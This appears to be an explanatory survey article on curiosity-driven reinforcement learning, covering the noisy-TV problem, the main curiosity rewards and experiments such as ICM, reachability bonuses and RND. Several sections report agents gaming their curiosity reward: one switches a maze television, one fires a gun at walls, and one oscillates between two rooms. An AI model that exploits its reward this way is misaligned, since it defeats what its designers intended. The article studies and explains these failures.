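# Noisy televisions and gamed curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

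## How curiosity is turned into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A person usually sets that reward, such as points in a video game or a signal for reaching the exit of a maze. Since about 1990, researchers have also built programs that compute their own reward for surprise, novelty or learning something, and they call this reward curiosity. It helps a program explore when nobody has told it what to look for. A long-standing weakness is that a program rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a source of pure randomness, such as a television tuned to static, because the static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

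The program that learns is the agent. At each time step it receives an observation (the pixels of a game screen, for instance) and picks an action, and the world returns a number, the reward, and the next observation. The policy is the rule for picking: π(a|o) is the probability of action a after observation o. In the standard formal version, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, set out, the agent sees observations and has no direct view of the state of the world behind them. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

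$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

where r is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later. The formula has no term for what the designer of the reward had in mind.

### Why the task reward is often not enough

An algorithm of this kind needs some reward to learn from, and many tasks give almost none until they are nearly complete. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a small humanoid robot that sits among objects, with a ball out of its reach. Its hand can push a joystick, the joystick moves a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. Suppose an engineer rewards the robot in proportion to the speed of the ball. Standard algorithms try small random variations on the current policy and keep the ones that earn more reward. But nearly every random sequence of motor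 commands misses even the joystick, so nearly every trial earns zero and the algorithm can't tell which variations are better.

The engineer could add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as shaping. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, call this notoriously hard, and it can backfire. Oudeyer gives the example of an infant who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. A reward for getting closer would bring him to the foot of the cupboard and keep him there, reaching up, when he needs to move away first to fetch a chair.

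Hence the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience at every step and which, as Burda and colleagues put it, is supposed to bridge the gaps between the rare rewards of the task. The usual recipe adds the two:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, which the task sets, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β weights the intrinsic reward relative to the extrinsic one. Some experiments drop rᵉ and train on curiosity alone. Schmidhuber (2010) points out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the same learning mechanism serves for both rewards. This is convenient, but it also creates a problem. With β at 0.5, two units of surprise count as much as one point in the game, whatever caused the surprise.

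### Four ways to put a number on curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. Alongside its policy the agent trains a model of its surroundings. Before each step the model assigns probabilities to what may come next, and the reward is the surprisal of what does come:

$$r^{i}_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

In Burda and colleagues' notation, used here, x is the observation, a is the action, and φ is a network that reduces an image to a shorter list of features. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so an event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and an event of probability 1/16 carries 4. If the model predicts a single point and treats its errors as Gaussian with a fixed variance, the formula reduces to the squared distance between prediction and outcome, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Burda and colleagues used this version.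 They note that the error may be high somewhere because the agent has spent little time there or because the dynamics are complex. Practice removes the first source of error but may never remove the second.

A novelty bonus needs only a tally. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has met observation s, the present time included, then

$$r^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The square root comes from statistics, where the typical error of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Plain counts break down on large problems, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. Two frames of a video game rarely match pixel for pixel, so almost every count would be one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore derived a "pseudo-count" from a density model, a program that learns how probable each frame is. *Benchmarking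 Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the steps. Take the probability ρ(s) that the model assigns to a frame, and the probability ρ′(s) that it would assign after one more look at the same frame. Then

$$\mathrm{PG} = \log \rho'(s) - \log \rho(s), \qquad \hat N(s) \approx \frac{1}{e^{\mathrm{PG}} - 1}$$

where PG stands for prediction gain. A frame that the model knows well gains little from another look, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus low. A plain tally makes a good check. If s has come up N times in n observations, then ρ is N/n, ρ′ is (N+1)/(n+1), and the formula gives back roughly N as long as s makes up a small share of the total. With this bonus Bellemare and colleagues obtained much better exploration on several hard Atari games, among them Montezuma's Revenge, which had a reputation for defeating learning agents.

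Information gain measures the change in the agent's beliefs. The agent holds a probability distribution p(θ) over hypotheses θ about how its world works, new data D turn this into p(θ|D), and the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\,\log\frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta)}$$

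Information gain is zero when the data don't change the beliefs. For a neural network, where θ stands for all the weights, nobody can compute it exactly. *VIME* (2016), short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, approximates the beliefs with a Bayesian neural network. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that using a separate Gaussian for each weight gives the divergence between the old and new beliefs a simple formula. Other methods train several models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. The same survey concludes that information gain is appealing in theory but remains hard to estimate efficiently and hard to use on difficult tasks.

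Learning progress is the drop in the model's error from one update to the next:

$$r^{i} = \varepsilon_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

Schmidhuber adds that the old and new models must be tested on the same data, because otherwise the difference may only show that the second test was easier. In principle the test should cover the agent's whole history, but that takes more computation with every step, so existing systems use only part of it. Hou and colleagues avoid keeping the old model by training a second network to estimate what its error would have been. They then subtract the current model's error from that estimate.

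The four families overlap. For example, prediction gain (PG), the quantity inside the pseudo-count, measures learning progress, meaning how much better the density model predicts a frame after seeing it once more. The novelty bonus is √(e^PG − 1), which is close to √PG when PG is small.

### Ignorance and noise

All four rewards respond to uncertainty, which has two sources. Hou and colleagues write the next observation as o′ = g(s′, a) + ε, where g is a fixed rule that links the new state and the action to what the agent sees, and ε is noise unrelated to the environment's dynamics. Uncertainty about g is reducible, or epistemic, because it shrinks with more data. The noise adds irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, since an agent can't learn to predict the next value of ε any better, however long it observes.

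For an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the two add up exactly:

$$H(o') = I(o';\theta) + H(o' \mid \theta)$$

The left side is the agent's expected surprisal at its next observation. The first term on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is the surprisal that would remain even if the agent knew which θ was true. A reward for prediction error includes both terms, while a reward for information gain includes only the first. As the agent learns its world, the first term shrinks, and what remains of the prediction-error reward comes from noise.

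In practice the boundary also depends on the model. A short program can compute every digit of π, but Schmidhuber observes that a simple statistical learner that uses only a limited window of past digits can do no better than guess the next one. A noisy TV is strictly a source of irreducible randomness, but a pattern that the agent's model can never learn has the same effect on the agent's reward.

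### A screen and a switch

In one example, an agent is in a room with a screen, a button and a switch. Each press of the button makes the screen show one of 16 images, picked independently and with equal probability. The first flip of the switch turns on a light, which is red or green with equal probability and keeps that colour from then on. At each time step, the agent can either press the button or flip the switch. It already knows the screen's rule, so the only thing left to learn is the colour of the light.

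Under prediction error, every press earns −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits, no matter how many came before it, so pressing forever earns a discounted total of 4/(1−γ) bits. Flipping the switch earns 1 bit the first time and nothing after that. Since a press would have earned 4 bits in the same step, the first flip loses 3 bits whatever the discount factor. Delaying the flip reduces the discounted loss but never turns it into a gain, so the policy that maximizes surprisal never flips the switch.

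A count bonus does better here, but it takes time. After 1,600 presses, each image has come up about 100 times, so the bonus for one more press is down to about 1/√100 = 0.1, while seeing the light for the first time would earn 1. This only works if the images repeat. A panel of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so under random flicker practically every image is new, every count is one, and the bonus stays at 1. A count bonus also rewards looking again at a light that will never change, with 0.71 the second time and 0.58 the third.

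Information gain is zero at the screen because no image changes what the agent believes about the next one. At the switch, the agent's belief in "red" goes from one half to either one or zero, a divergence of 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Learning progress gives the same values. An update leaves the model's expected error at 4 bits at the screen but reduces it from 1 bit to zero at the switch.

| Curiosity reward | Screen, per press | Switch, first flip | Light, seen again |
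|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4 bits, for ever | 1 bit | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | about 0.1 after 1,600 presses; 1 for ever if every image is new | 1 | 0.71, 0.58, … |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

The rewards for the screen are zero only because the agent already knows the screen's rule. An agent that doesn't yet know a random source's rule can still learn its probabilities. In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) built a world of ten states in which nine behaved predictably and the tenth sent the agent to a random state whatever it did. They rewarded the agent for changes in its estimates of the transition probabilities. The agent learned to take the quickest route to the random state from every other state, which was the right policy because only that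 state had much left to learn about. After many visits, the reward there falls towards zero in proportion to one over the number of visits.

In their experiments, the curious agents at first learned much worse models than an agent that moved at random. After 1,024 steps, the summed divergence from the true probabilities was 65 to 68 for the curious agents and 3 for the random one. By 16,384 steps the curious agents were ahead, with errors of about 2.4 against 4.1. In a version with 100 states, the curious agent needed 26 million steps to come close to a complete model, while random search needed 1.6 billion. A curiosity reward can therefore be working even when the agent spends time in front of noise, as long as the reward declines once the agent has learned what it can from the source.

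### The problem in 1991

In 2018 Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent control it, but the problem goes back to the first papers on artificial curiosity. In 1990, and again in a 1991 paper on "curiosity and boredom", Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model predicted wrongly. As the model learned from its mistakes, the errors and the reward would shrink, and the controller would become "bored" and move on. This works only if the errors do shrink. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) wrote that the first version had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that they would.

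Schmidhuber (1991) dropped that assumption in his second paper of the year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. He warned that in an environment with randomness, the controller will "focus on parts of the environmental dynamics which are inherently unpredictable" and keep collecting reward although nobody can expect the model to improve. He also noted that some parts of a world are learnable but hard, so a system that should start with the easy parts needs an estimate of how much it can learn from each. He addressed both problems by rewarding improvement. A second network, the confidence module, learned to predict the size of the world model's errors, and the agent's reward was the change in that prediction after each update. In a region of pure noise, the errors are large but steady, so the agent earns nothing in the long run.

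The 1991 paper tested its agent in a small two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The agent's model of the fixed part improved up to ten times faster than under random search. Random search was the only comparison, as it was for Storck and colleagues four years later. The paper argued that an agent rewarded for errors would get stuck on noise, but it did not test such an agent. It was right to distinguish error from improvement, and most later fixes try to make that distinction work with large neural networks, where improvement is much harder to measure than error.

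Some people, including Elon Musk, have since proposed curiosity as a value that would make a very powerful AI safe. Experiments with curious agents are relevant to this proposal because they show what a system does when it maximizes a curiosity reward, and how far that can be from what its designers meant by curiosity.

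## Agents that made their own noise: the maze television and the firing agent

In 2018, two research groups put agents in 3D mazes and rewarded them for prediction error, a design Schmidhuber had warned about in 1991. In one maze the agent could change the channel on a television, and in the other it could fire a gun. Both actions changed the view in ways the agent's model failed to predict, so the agents kept earning curiosity reward without reaching the goal. Both experiments also used a version of the reward designed to ignore noise.

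### Features that keep what the agent affects

Burda and colleagues used the squared-error version of the prediction-error reward:

$$r_t = \big\|f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\big\|_2^2$$

Here f is the forward model, which predicts the features φ of the next frame. The reward for an event therefore depends on what φ keeps. If φ keeps the whole image, the model has to predict every pixel. Agents trained this way did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error.

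In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent's model will never predict where each leaf goes, so the agent keeps getting a curiosity reward for watching, even though the leaves make no difference to anything it does. The researchers argue that good features should cover whatever the agent can control and whatever can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else, and should leave out the leaves.

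To find such features without designing them by hand, Pathak and colleagues trained a second network, the inverse model g, on a guessing task:

$$\hat a_t = g\big(\phi(x_t),\, \phi(x_{t+1})\big)$$

The inverse model takes the features of two successive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts g and φ together to improve this prediction. A turn to the left shifts every wall in view, so recording the walls' positions in φ helps identify the action. Recording the leaves doesn't help, because they move the same way whatever the agent does. The forward model then predicts these inverse-dynamics features, and its error is the reward. Pathak and colleagues called this arrangement the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM.

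The researchers tested ICM in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The only task reward came from finding a vest in a map of nine rooms. Starting 270 steps away, the agent with ICM learned to find the vest every time, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. VIME, the information-gain method, averaged 46% on this task, though with a different underlying algorithm. Starting 350 steps away, ICM reached a perfect score in about two thirds of its runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded.

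They then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. ICM still got a perfect score from the nearer start, but the pixel version, which had solved the same task without the noise, struggled. Pathak and colleagues concluded that their agent would "receive no rewards for reaching environmental states that are inherently unpredictable". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the noise was always there and the agent's actions could not change it.

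### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues compared inverse-dynamics features with raw pixels, variational autoencoder features, and random features. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image and learns to rebuild it. Its features are compact but may keep noise from the image. Random features come from a network with fixed random weights. They may miss something important, but they never change for a given image, which makes it easier for a forward model to learn to predict them. Inverse-dynamics features change during training, and they can leave out things that matter but that the agent can't immediately affect.

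The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. In the games, the agents received no task reward, and the researchers used the score only to measure how well the agents played. The researchers also withheld the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal much of the task.

Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of training, the shares were about 71% and 67%. A random agent is a weak baseline, but these agents were never rewarded for scoring. In Mario, Pathak and colleagues' curious agent had crossed about 30% of the first level. Burda and colleagues' agent, trained for far longer and on 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A four-legged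 robot learned something like walking, and an agent with a paddle learned to keep hitting two balls.

After training on Mario's first level, agents with either kind of feature learned faster on the second. On a third level, where the colours change from day to night, only agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited from the earlier training.

Burda and colleagues give much of the credit for the good scores to the game designers, who guide players through a game by arranging its challenges in a sequence. In Breakout, for example, each brick that the ball knocks out earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore goes roughly where the designer wanted the player to go. Burda and colleagues don't test this explanation, for instance by comparing games with environments that nobody designed. If they are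 right, the good scores owe as much to the games as to the curiosity reward, and there is no reason to expect them in environments where nobody has arranged for novel situations to be valuable ones.

There were exceptions even among the Atari games, as the curious agents did worse than random ones in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues say this happens when the score has little to do with exploration, or when the agent explores inefficiently.

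OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a later post by Burda and Edwards, reports that in Bowling the curious agent learned to play better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. They think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard's flashing after a strike, which was hard to predict. If so, the scoreboard worked like a small television that the agent could switch on only by playing well, and the score rose only because the flashing happened to follow strikes.

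### The television in the maze

None of the game experiments produced an agent stuck on noise. Atari games contain little randomness, and OpenAI describes Montezuma's Revenge as largely deterministic. Burda and colleagues therefore built an environment to produce the problem. Their result is good evidence that the failure can happen, but not of how often it would happen in environments that weren't designed to cause it.

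The researchers used a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, look 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The agent did not find the goal in any trial without a curiosity reward, but it typically learned to reach the goal every time when curiosity was added to the task reward. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel.

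This action defeats inverse-dynamics features because a changed picture on the screen shows that the agent pressed the button. An inverse model with access to the picture therefore predicts the action better than one without it, so training pushes φ to encode the picture. In principle, φ could encode only that the picture had changed, which the forward model could predict from the action, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Once φ encodes any information about which channel is on, the forward model has to predict a random draw.

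The size of the resulting reward is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that there are K equally likely channels and that φ gives each one its own feature, which is 1 when that channel is on and 0 otherwise. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 1/K for every feature, and its error is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 + (K-1)\,\frac{1}{K^2} = 1-\frac{1}{K}$$

With two channels, each press earns 0.5, and with 30 channels it earns 0.97. More training doesn't lower these rewards, because the forecast is already the best possible. Random features offer no better protection, since a network not trained to ignore the screen will usually keep some information about the picture.

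The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but when the researchers let the runs go on long enough, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. Edwards told the news site Quartz that agents left the television only when their surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next thing on it. This means that the prediction error elsewhere was higher than the error from another channel change, which should happen less often as the model learns the maze. The reward for reaching the goal, however, stays at 1 no matter how often the agent collects it, so an agent that has found the goal a few times has a lasting reason to go back. The paper doesn't establish which of these got the agents away from the screen. Its curves also average only three runs unless otherwise noted, so the finding that some agents eventually reached the goal consistently rests on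 a small sample.

Other accounts made the result sound more absolute. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability*, wrote that the agent "learns to switch channels forever", and Quartz called the television irresistible. But some of the agents in the maze left the television. They also had a task reward, whereas an agent that perfectly maximized prediction error might well stay forever.

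### The agent that kept firing

Savinov and colleagues found their example by accident while comparing their new curiosity method with ICM in DeepMind Lab, a simulator that generates 3D mazes. They kept the simulator's nine standard actions. Eight move or turn the agent, and the ninth fires a gun, which was of no use in the mazes.

Each episode took place in a new maze with new wall textures and lasted two minutes. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and the simulator moved it to a random spot to try again. In the harder versions, either the agent never started in the same room as the goal or doors made the routes longer. Every agent used the same basic learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and trained for 20 million steps on hundreds of mazes. The researchers then tested each agent on hundreds of other mazes and averaged the results over 30 runs.

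In the harder mazes, researchers saw the ICM agent fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gun as a laser-like gadget that tags the walls, and each tag gave the agent a large surprise reward. The firing became more prominent when the researchers removed the task reward and left only curiosity. The area the agent covered rose for a while and then shrank, ending at 72 on a scale based on the number of grid cells visited, compared with 191 for PPO with no reward at all.

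Firing didn't fully explain ICM's poor exploration. When Savinov and colleagues removed the firing action and retrained the agents, ICM's coverage was still only 87, against 217 for plain PPO. They suspect from the videos that the agent got stuck close to walls with varied textures. Near a wall, a small movement changes most of the view, so even turning on the spot can produce a large prediction error.

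No model can predict the television's random channels, but Savinov and Lillicrap point out that predicting the result of tagging a wall with the gun should be possible in theory. This prediction was too hard for a standard agent, as the digits of π are for a simple statistical learner. A better model might have learned what a shot does to a wall, and the reward for firing would then have faded.

### A bonus for places that take effort to reach

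Savinov and colleagues' own method rewards the agent for views many steps away from those it has already seen in the current episode, and doesn't predict anything. Changing a channel or firing a gun takes one step, so neither should earn a reward.

The method has to estimate distance from images alone. The researchers let an agent move at random and took pairs of frames it had seen. They labelled a pair "near" if the frames were at most k steps apart, and "far" if the gap was several times larger. They left out the pairs in between to make the two classes easier to tell apart. A network trained on these pairs outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when it predicts that the agent could get from one view to the other within k steps. For the main results k was 5, and the network classified about 93% of the pairs in a validation set correctly. In a second version, the network kept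 training alongside the agent, on the agent's own experience.

The bonus for each step then comes from the following procedure:

1. The agent begins the episode with an empty memory.
2. At each step, the first half of the network reduces the current view to a list of 512 numbers.
3. The second half compares this list with every entry in the memory and gives each comparison a score c₁, c₂ and so on.
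4. The algorithm takes the 90th percentile of these scores as the overall similarity C. The highest score would fit the idea better, but then one mistaken comparison could cancel the bonus.
5. The agent receives the bonus b from the formula below.
6. If b is above a threshold, the current view goes into the memory. The memory holds 200 entries, and when it is full the new entry replaces one at random.
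7. At the end of the episode, the algorithm empties the memory.

$$b = \alpha\,(\kappa - C)$$

α sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward, and κ is the value of C above which the bonus is negative. In DeepMind Lab, α was 0.03, κ was 0.5 and the threshold in step 6 was zero. A view that closely matches the memory, with C at 0.9, reduces the agent's reward by 0.012, and an unfamiliar view, with C at 0.1, increases it by 0.012. An agent that runs in circles therefore loses reward from its second lap on. Step 6 matters because if the memory stored every view, the current one would always be a single step from the latest entry, and the agent would never earn a bonus.

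A television should stop giving reward under this scheme for two separate reasons. Savinov and Lillicrap stress that the number of channels is limited, so all the shows eventually end up in the memory. As with the count bonus, this works only if the pictures repeat. The paper argues that the view after a press is one step from the view before it. That could hold even for pictures the agent has never seen, but the network then has to recognize that a room with a new picture on its screen is still the same room.

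The method worked well in the mazes. The table lists average points per episode for the two hard tasks and the area score for agents trained without task reward.

| Method | Distant start | Maze with doors | Area covered | Area covered, no gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 | 217 |
| PPO with ICM | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability bonus, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 | 492 |
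| Reachability bonus, network trained alongside | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 | 457 |
| Bonus for the true grid cells visited | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 | 795 |

Each goal was worth 10 points, so the agent with a distant start reached the goal about two and a half times per episode, compared with about once for ICM. Savinov and colleagues report at least twice as many goals and at least four times as much area, though the averages in the table put the area at more than six times as much. The agent covered about two and a half times as much area as it did with no curiosity. The agent in the last row received a bonus based on its actual coordinates, which the other methods don't have, and its results show that there is still a good deal of room for improvement.

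The researchers were testing their own method against a rival, but they took some care to make the comparison fair. They checked their copy of ICM against its published results in VizDoom, tuned every method and counted the network's training data as part of their own method's budget. The VizDoom maze had a fixed layout, and the agent could only move forward and turn. Agents trained with either method learned to reach the goal every time there, but those with the reachability bonus learned at least twice as fast. In the easiest of the DeepMind Lab tasks, the version with the network trained beforehand did no better than plain PPO.

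### Random pictures, and where the remedy could fail

Savinov and colleagues then added a television to their own mazes by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images wherever it went. In one series of tests, a special action switched the image to another from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In another, the quarter showed fresh noise at every step. In the last, the noise changed only when the agent used the special action. The results for the task with a distant start were as follows.

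| Method | No television | 30 pictures, on demand | Noise at every step | Noise on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 8.6 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| PPO with ICM | 11.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reachability bonus, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Reachability bonus, network trained alongside | 40.5 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Bonus for the true grid cells visited | 54.3 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

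The paper calls its method reasonably robust, and it outscored PPO and ICM in every test, though sometimes narrowly. With 30 pictures, the version trained beforehand lost 70% of its score and finished only about one point above PPO with no bonus. The bonus did not cause all of this loss. The grid-cell bonus does not depend on images, yet the agent that received it still lost about a third of its score, presumably because a cluttered view makes the maze harder to learn.

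The version trained beforehand also scored lower with more pictures, falling from 13.8 with 3 to 10.2 with 10 and 7.4 with 30. This would be expected if the method relied partly on having every picture in its memory, since a larger set takes longer to store. Pure noise on demand never repeats, yet it lowered the score less than the 30 pictures did. Perhaps patches of static look similar enough for the network to treat them as the same, while a cat and a horse look different.

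The results depend heavily on the network that estimates distance. When Savinov and colleagues trained it in a single room whose wall textures never changed and then used it in the mazes, the agent's area score was 43 and its points with a distant start were 0.8, both far below plain PPO. When they replaced the comparison half of the network with a simple formula, the scores were 48 and 5.8. A poor distance estimate can therefore be worse than no curiosity reward. Training the network on a mixture of 30 different levels gave 348 and 19.3, so it doesn't have to be trained only on the environment where the agent will use it. The method also takes 1.84 times as long to run as PPO alone, compared with 1.09 times for ICM.

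The bonus also depends on places looking different from one another. For an experiment with a simulated ant, the researchers had to cover the floor with randomly textured tiles, because the standard floor is uniform or repetitive and a camera would record nothing new. A long corridor with identical walls would cause the same difficulty. And since the bonus measures effort, it might still reward noise that takes effort to produce. An agent that can't earn the bonus with a remote control could earn it by turning a crank that produced a new random pattern every twenty turns, because each pattern would lie more than k steps from the last. Savinov and colleagues didn't test this kind of noise.

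Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, found a limit in the yes-or-no judgment. They trained the same kind of classifier in a small spiral maze and compared its output with the real distances. It recognized nearby positions but gave nearly the same answer for most others, whether moderately or very far away. Their replacement estimates the expected number of steps between two views and rewards the agent according to the smallest distance between its current view and any in its memory. In a set of randomly generated grid mazes, the older bonus did fairly well and the new one did better. When they added noise to every observation, a leading count-based method failed completely and theirs kept working, but they did not test Savinov and colleagues' bonus this way.

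### Noise on demand

In both mazes, the agent controlled the noise. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, distinguish noise that is always present, noise that depends on where the agent is, and noise that appears only when the agent takes a certain action. They write that inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter out the first kind, but may fail when the agent's actions produce the noise. Pathak and colleagues' filter sorts changes by whether they involve the agent, not by whether they can be predicted. It can remove white noise over part of the screen, which is unpredictable and unrelated to the agent. But it lets through a random channel that the agent chose to switch to, because the agent caused the change, even though it can never predict it.

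Noise also affects training differently when the agent controls it. If noise adds the same expected bonus c to every step, whatever the agent does, every policy's total rises by c/(1−γ) and the best policy is still the best. If the bonus comes only when the agent presses a button, only policies that press it benefit, and a learning algorithm that searches for actions with higher reward will find them. Leaves in a breeze are an intermediate case, because the agent can't move the leaves but can decide to stay and watch.

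Savinov and colleagues' tests fit this account only in part. For the reachability bonus with its network trained alongside the agent, noise on demand did much more harm than noise at every step, with scores of 12.5 and 26.0. ICM's two scores were almost the same, 5.7 and 6.0, and both were below the score of PPO with no curiosity. So noise that the agent couldn't control seems to have hurt ICM as well, which Pathak and colleagues had not seen in their simpler maze. The difference may be small because the ICM agent presumably still had its gun, and so could already produce unpredictable images without a television.

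## Bonuses designed to filter out noise

Pathak and colleagues tried to keep noise out of the curiosity reward by limiting what the agent's model had to predict. Later researchers changed the prediction problem or how it was scored. Random network distillation uses a prediction problem with no random part. Aleatoric uncertainty estimation subtracts the expected amount of noise from the prediction error, and Curiosity in Hindsight gives the model the random part of each event before measuring its error. All of these methods did better than ordinary prediction error in some noisy environments, but all can still fail.

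### Copying a random network

Two months after their large-scale study, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a reward that they call RND for short. It uses the same kind of untrained network that had supplied the random features in that study. This target network, f, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and learns to output the same numbers. The reward is the squared error of the copy:

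$$r^{i}_t = \big\|\hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|_2^2$$

The predictor receives the new observation as input, so it doesn't have to predict the future. The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only to test how familiar an observation is. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, and the predictor trains on whatever the agent has seen, so a large error suggests that the agent is somewhere new. Although RND computes a prediction error, it works more like a novelty bonus than like the error of a forward model.

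Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. Ordinary training did not make the predictor generalize well enough to copy the target network exactly. A perfect learner could do so, and the reward would then be zero everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. RND therefore works partly because its predictor is an imperfect learner.

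The paper lists four sources of prediction error:

1. **Amount of training data.** The model has seen few similar examples.
2. **Stochasticity.** The correct answer is itself random.
3. **Model misspecification.** The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the problem.
4. **Learning dynamics.** A good solution exists within the model's reach, but training fails to find it.

A forward model's error can come from any of the four sources, but only a lack of data gives the agent a good reason to explore. RND removes stochasticity as a source of error because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It also removes misspecification if the predictor network can represent the target. In the room with the screen and the switch, the predictor's error on the 16 images should shrink much as the count bonus does. But RND doesn't remove error caused by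 learning dynamics, and an agent can't gather enough data about a screen that never repeats an image.

### Scores in Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. They used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. This prevents an agent from relying on a memorized sequence of moves and makes the next frame partly random.

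One comparison agent was trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but without a curiosity reward. Another was trained on the error of a forward model with random features, with the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | PPO alone | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
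| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent did worse than the agent with no curiosity at all. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, whether a step took it across depended on whether the game repeated an action (a "sticky action"). The forward model couldn't predict which room would come next, so its error stayed high. With RND, both rooms soon became familiar and earned little bonus. This is better evidence than the maze television of how easily the noisy-TV problem arises, because the researchers had added sticky actions for an unrelated reason, not to trap the agent.

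The RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed it. Even without task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and found 21 in one run. To finish the level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, although opening nearer doors earns an immediate reward. RND gave the agent too little incentive to save the keys, and it only rarely found the solution by chance.

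Some of the success came from how the researchers combined the two rewards. They let the agent count future curiosity rewards beyond the end of a game, so that it would be less likely to avoid a risky jump towards a new room. They counted points only within a single game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat the cycle forever. The researchers therefore estimated the long-run value of each reward separately and added the estimates.

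The scores also depend on the training budget and on chance. Most of the experiments used about two billion frames of play. When the researchers repeated one setting with ten runs instead of the earlier five, the average changed a great deal. They think this was largely because a run's score depends on early choices, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) lists two scores for RND in Montezuma's Revenge after 50 million frames: 377 from an earlier paper and 2,475 from the researchers' own run.

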